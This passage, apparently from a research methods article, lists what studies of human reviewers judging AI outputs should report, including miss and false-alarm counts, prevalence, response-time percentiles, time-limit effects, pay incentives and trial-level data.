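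- Counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct approvals for every condition. Recovering them from p, A and E works tolerably when half of the outputs are bad, since rounding each figure to the nearest percentage point shifts the miss rate by at most 1.5 points. When 5% are bad, the same rounding can shift it by 15 points. If the outputs come with confidence ratings, the counts for each rating are better still, and the report should say how "not sure" was scored.

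- Prevalence, both in the test and in the population the results are meant to describe. Wen and colleagues deliberately balanced correct and incorrect outputs in most of their sample, then reweighted the results. Their reviewers therefore worked with a different mix from the one behind the published error rates. What reviewers believed about the mix matters too, and Recchia and colleagues told theirs that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

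- Response times for each combination of verdict and ground truth, at several percentiles. An overall mean can't show whether misses were quicker than hits, which is one sign of a starting point near approval. Means are also fragile. Yang and colleagues left 56 records out of their timing analysis, the longest of which was 3,244 minutes, or 54 hours. Spread over about 3,000 assessments, that one record would have added a minute to the average.

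- The share of verdicts given at or near the limit, separately for good and bad outputs. An average of 11.4 minutes under a 20-minute limit could mean that everyone finished comfortably. It could also mean that 40% of evaluators ran the full 20 minutes and the rest took less than six.

- Pay, penalties and screening. Researchers should give the payment for each kind of verdict and say whether people earn more by finishing sooner. With a fixed payment per item, a fast guess can pay far better per hour than a careful review. They should also report how many reviewers they removed and why, preferably with results for the full group, because removing people who approve too readily changes the average c.

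- Trial-level data, with one row for each verdict. Each row needs codes for the reviewer and the output, the condition, the position in the session, the ground truth, the verdict, any confidence rating, the time limit, and the times at which the reviewer opened the item and made the choice. Timeouts need rows as well. Other researchers can then fit mixed or diffusion models and test explanations that the original team did not consider. Recchia and colleagues could examine the role of deference in the 2022 study only because its authors shared complete transcripts.
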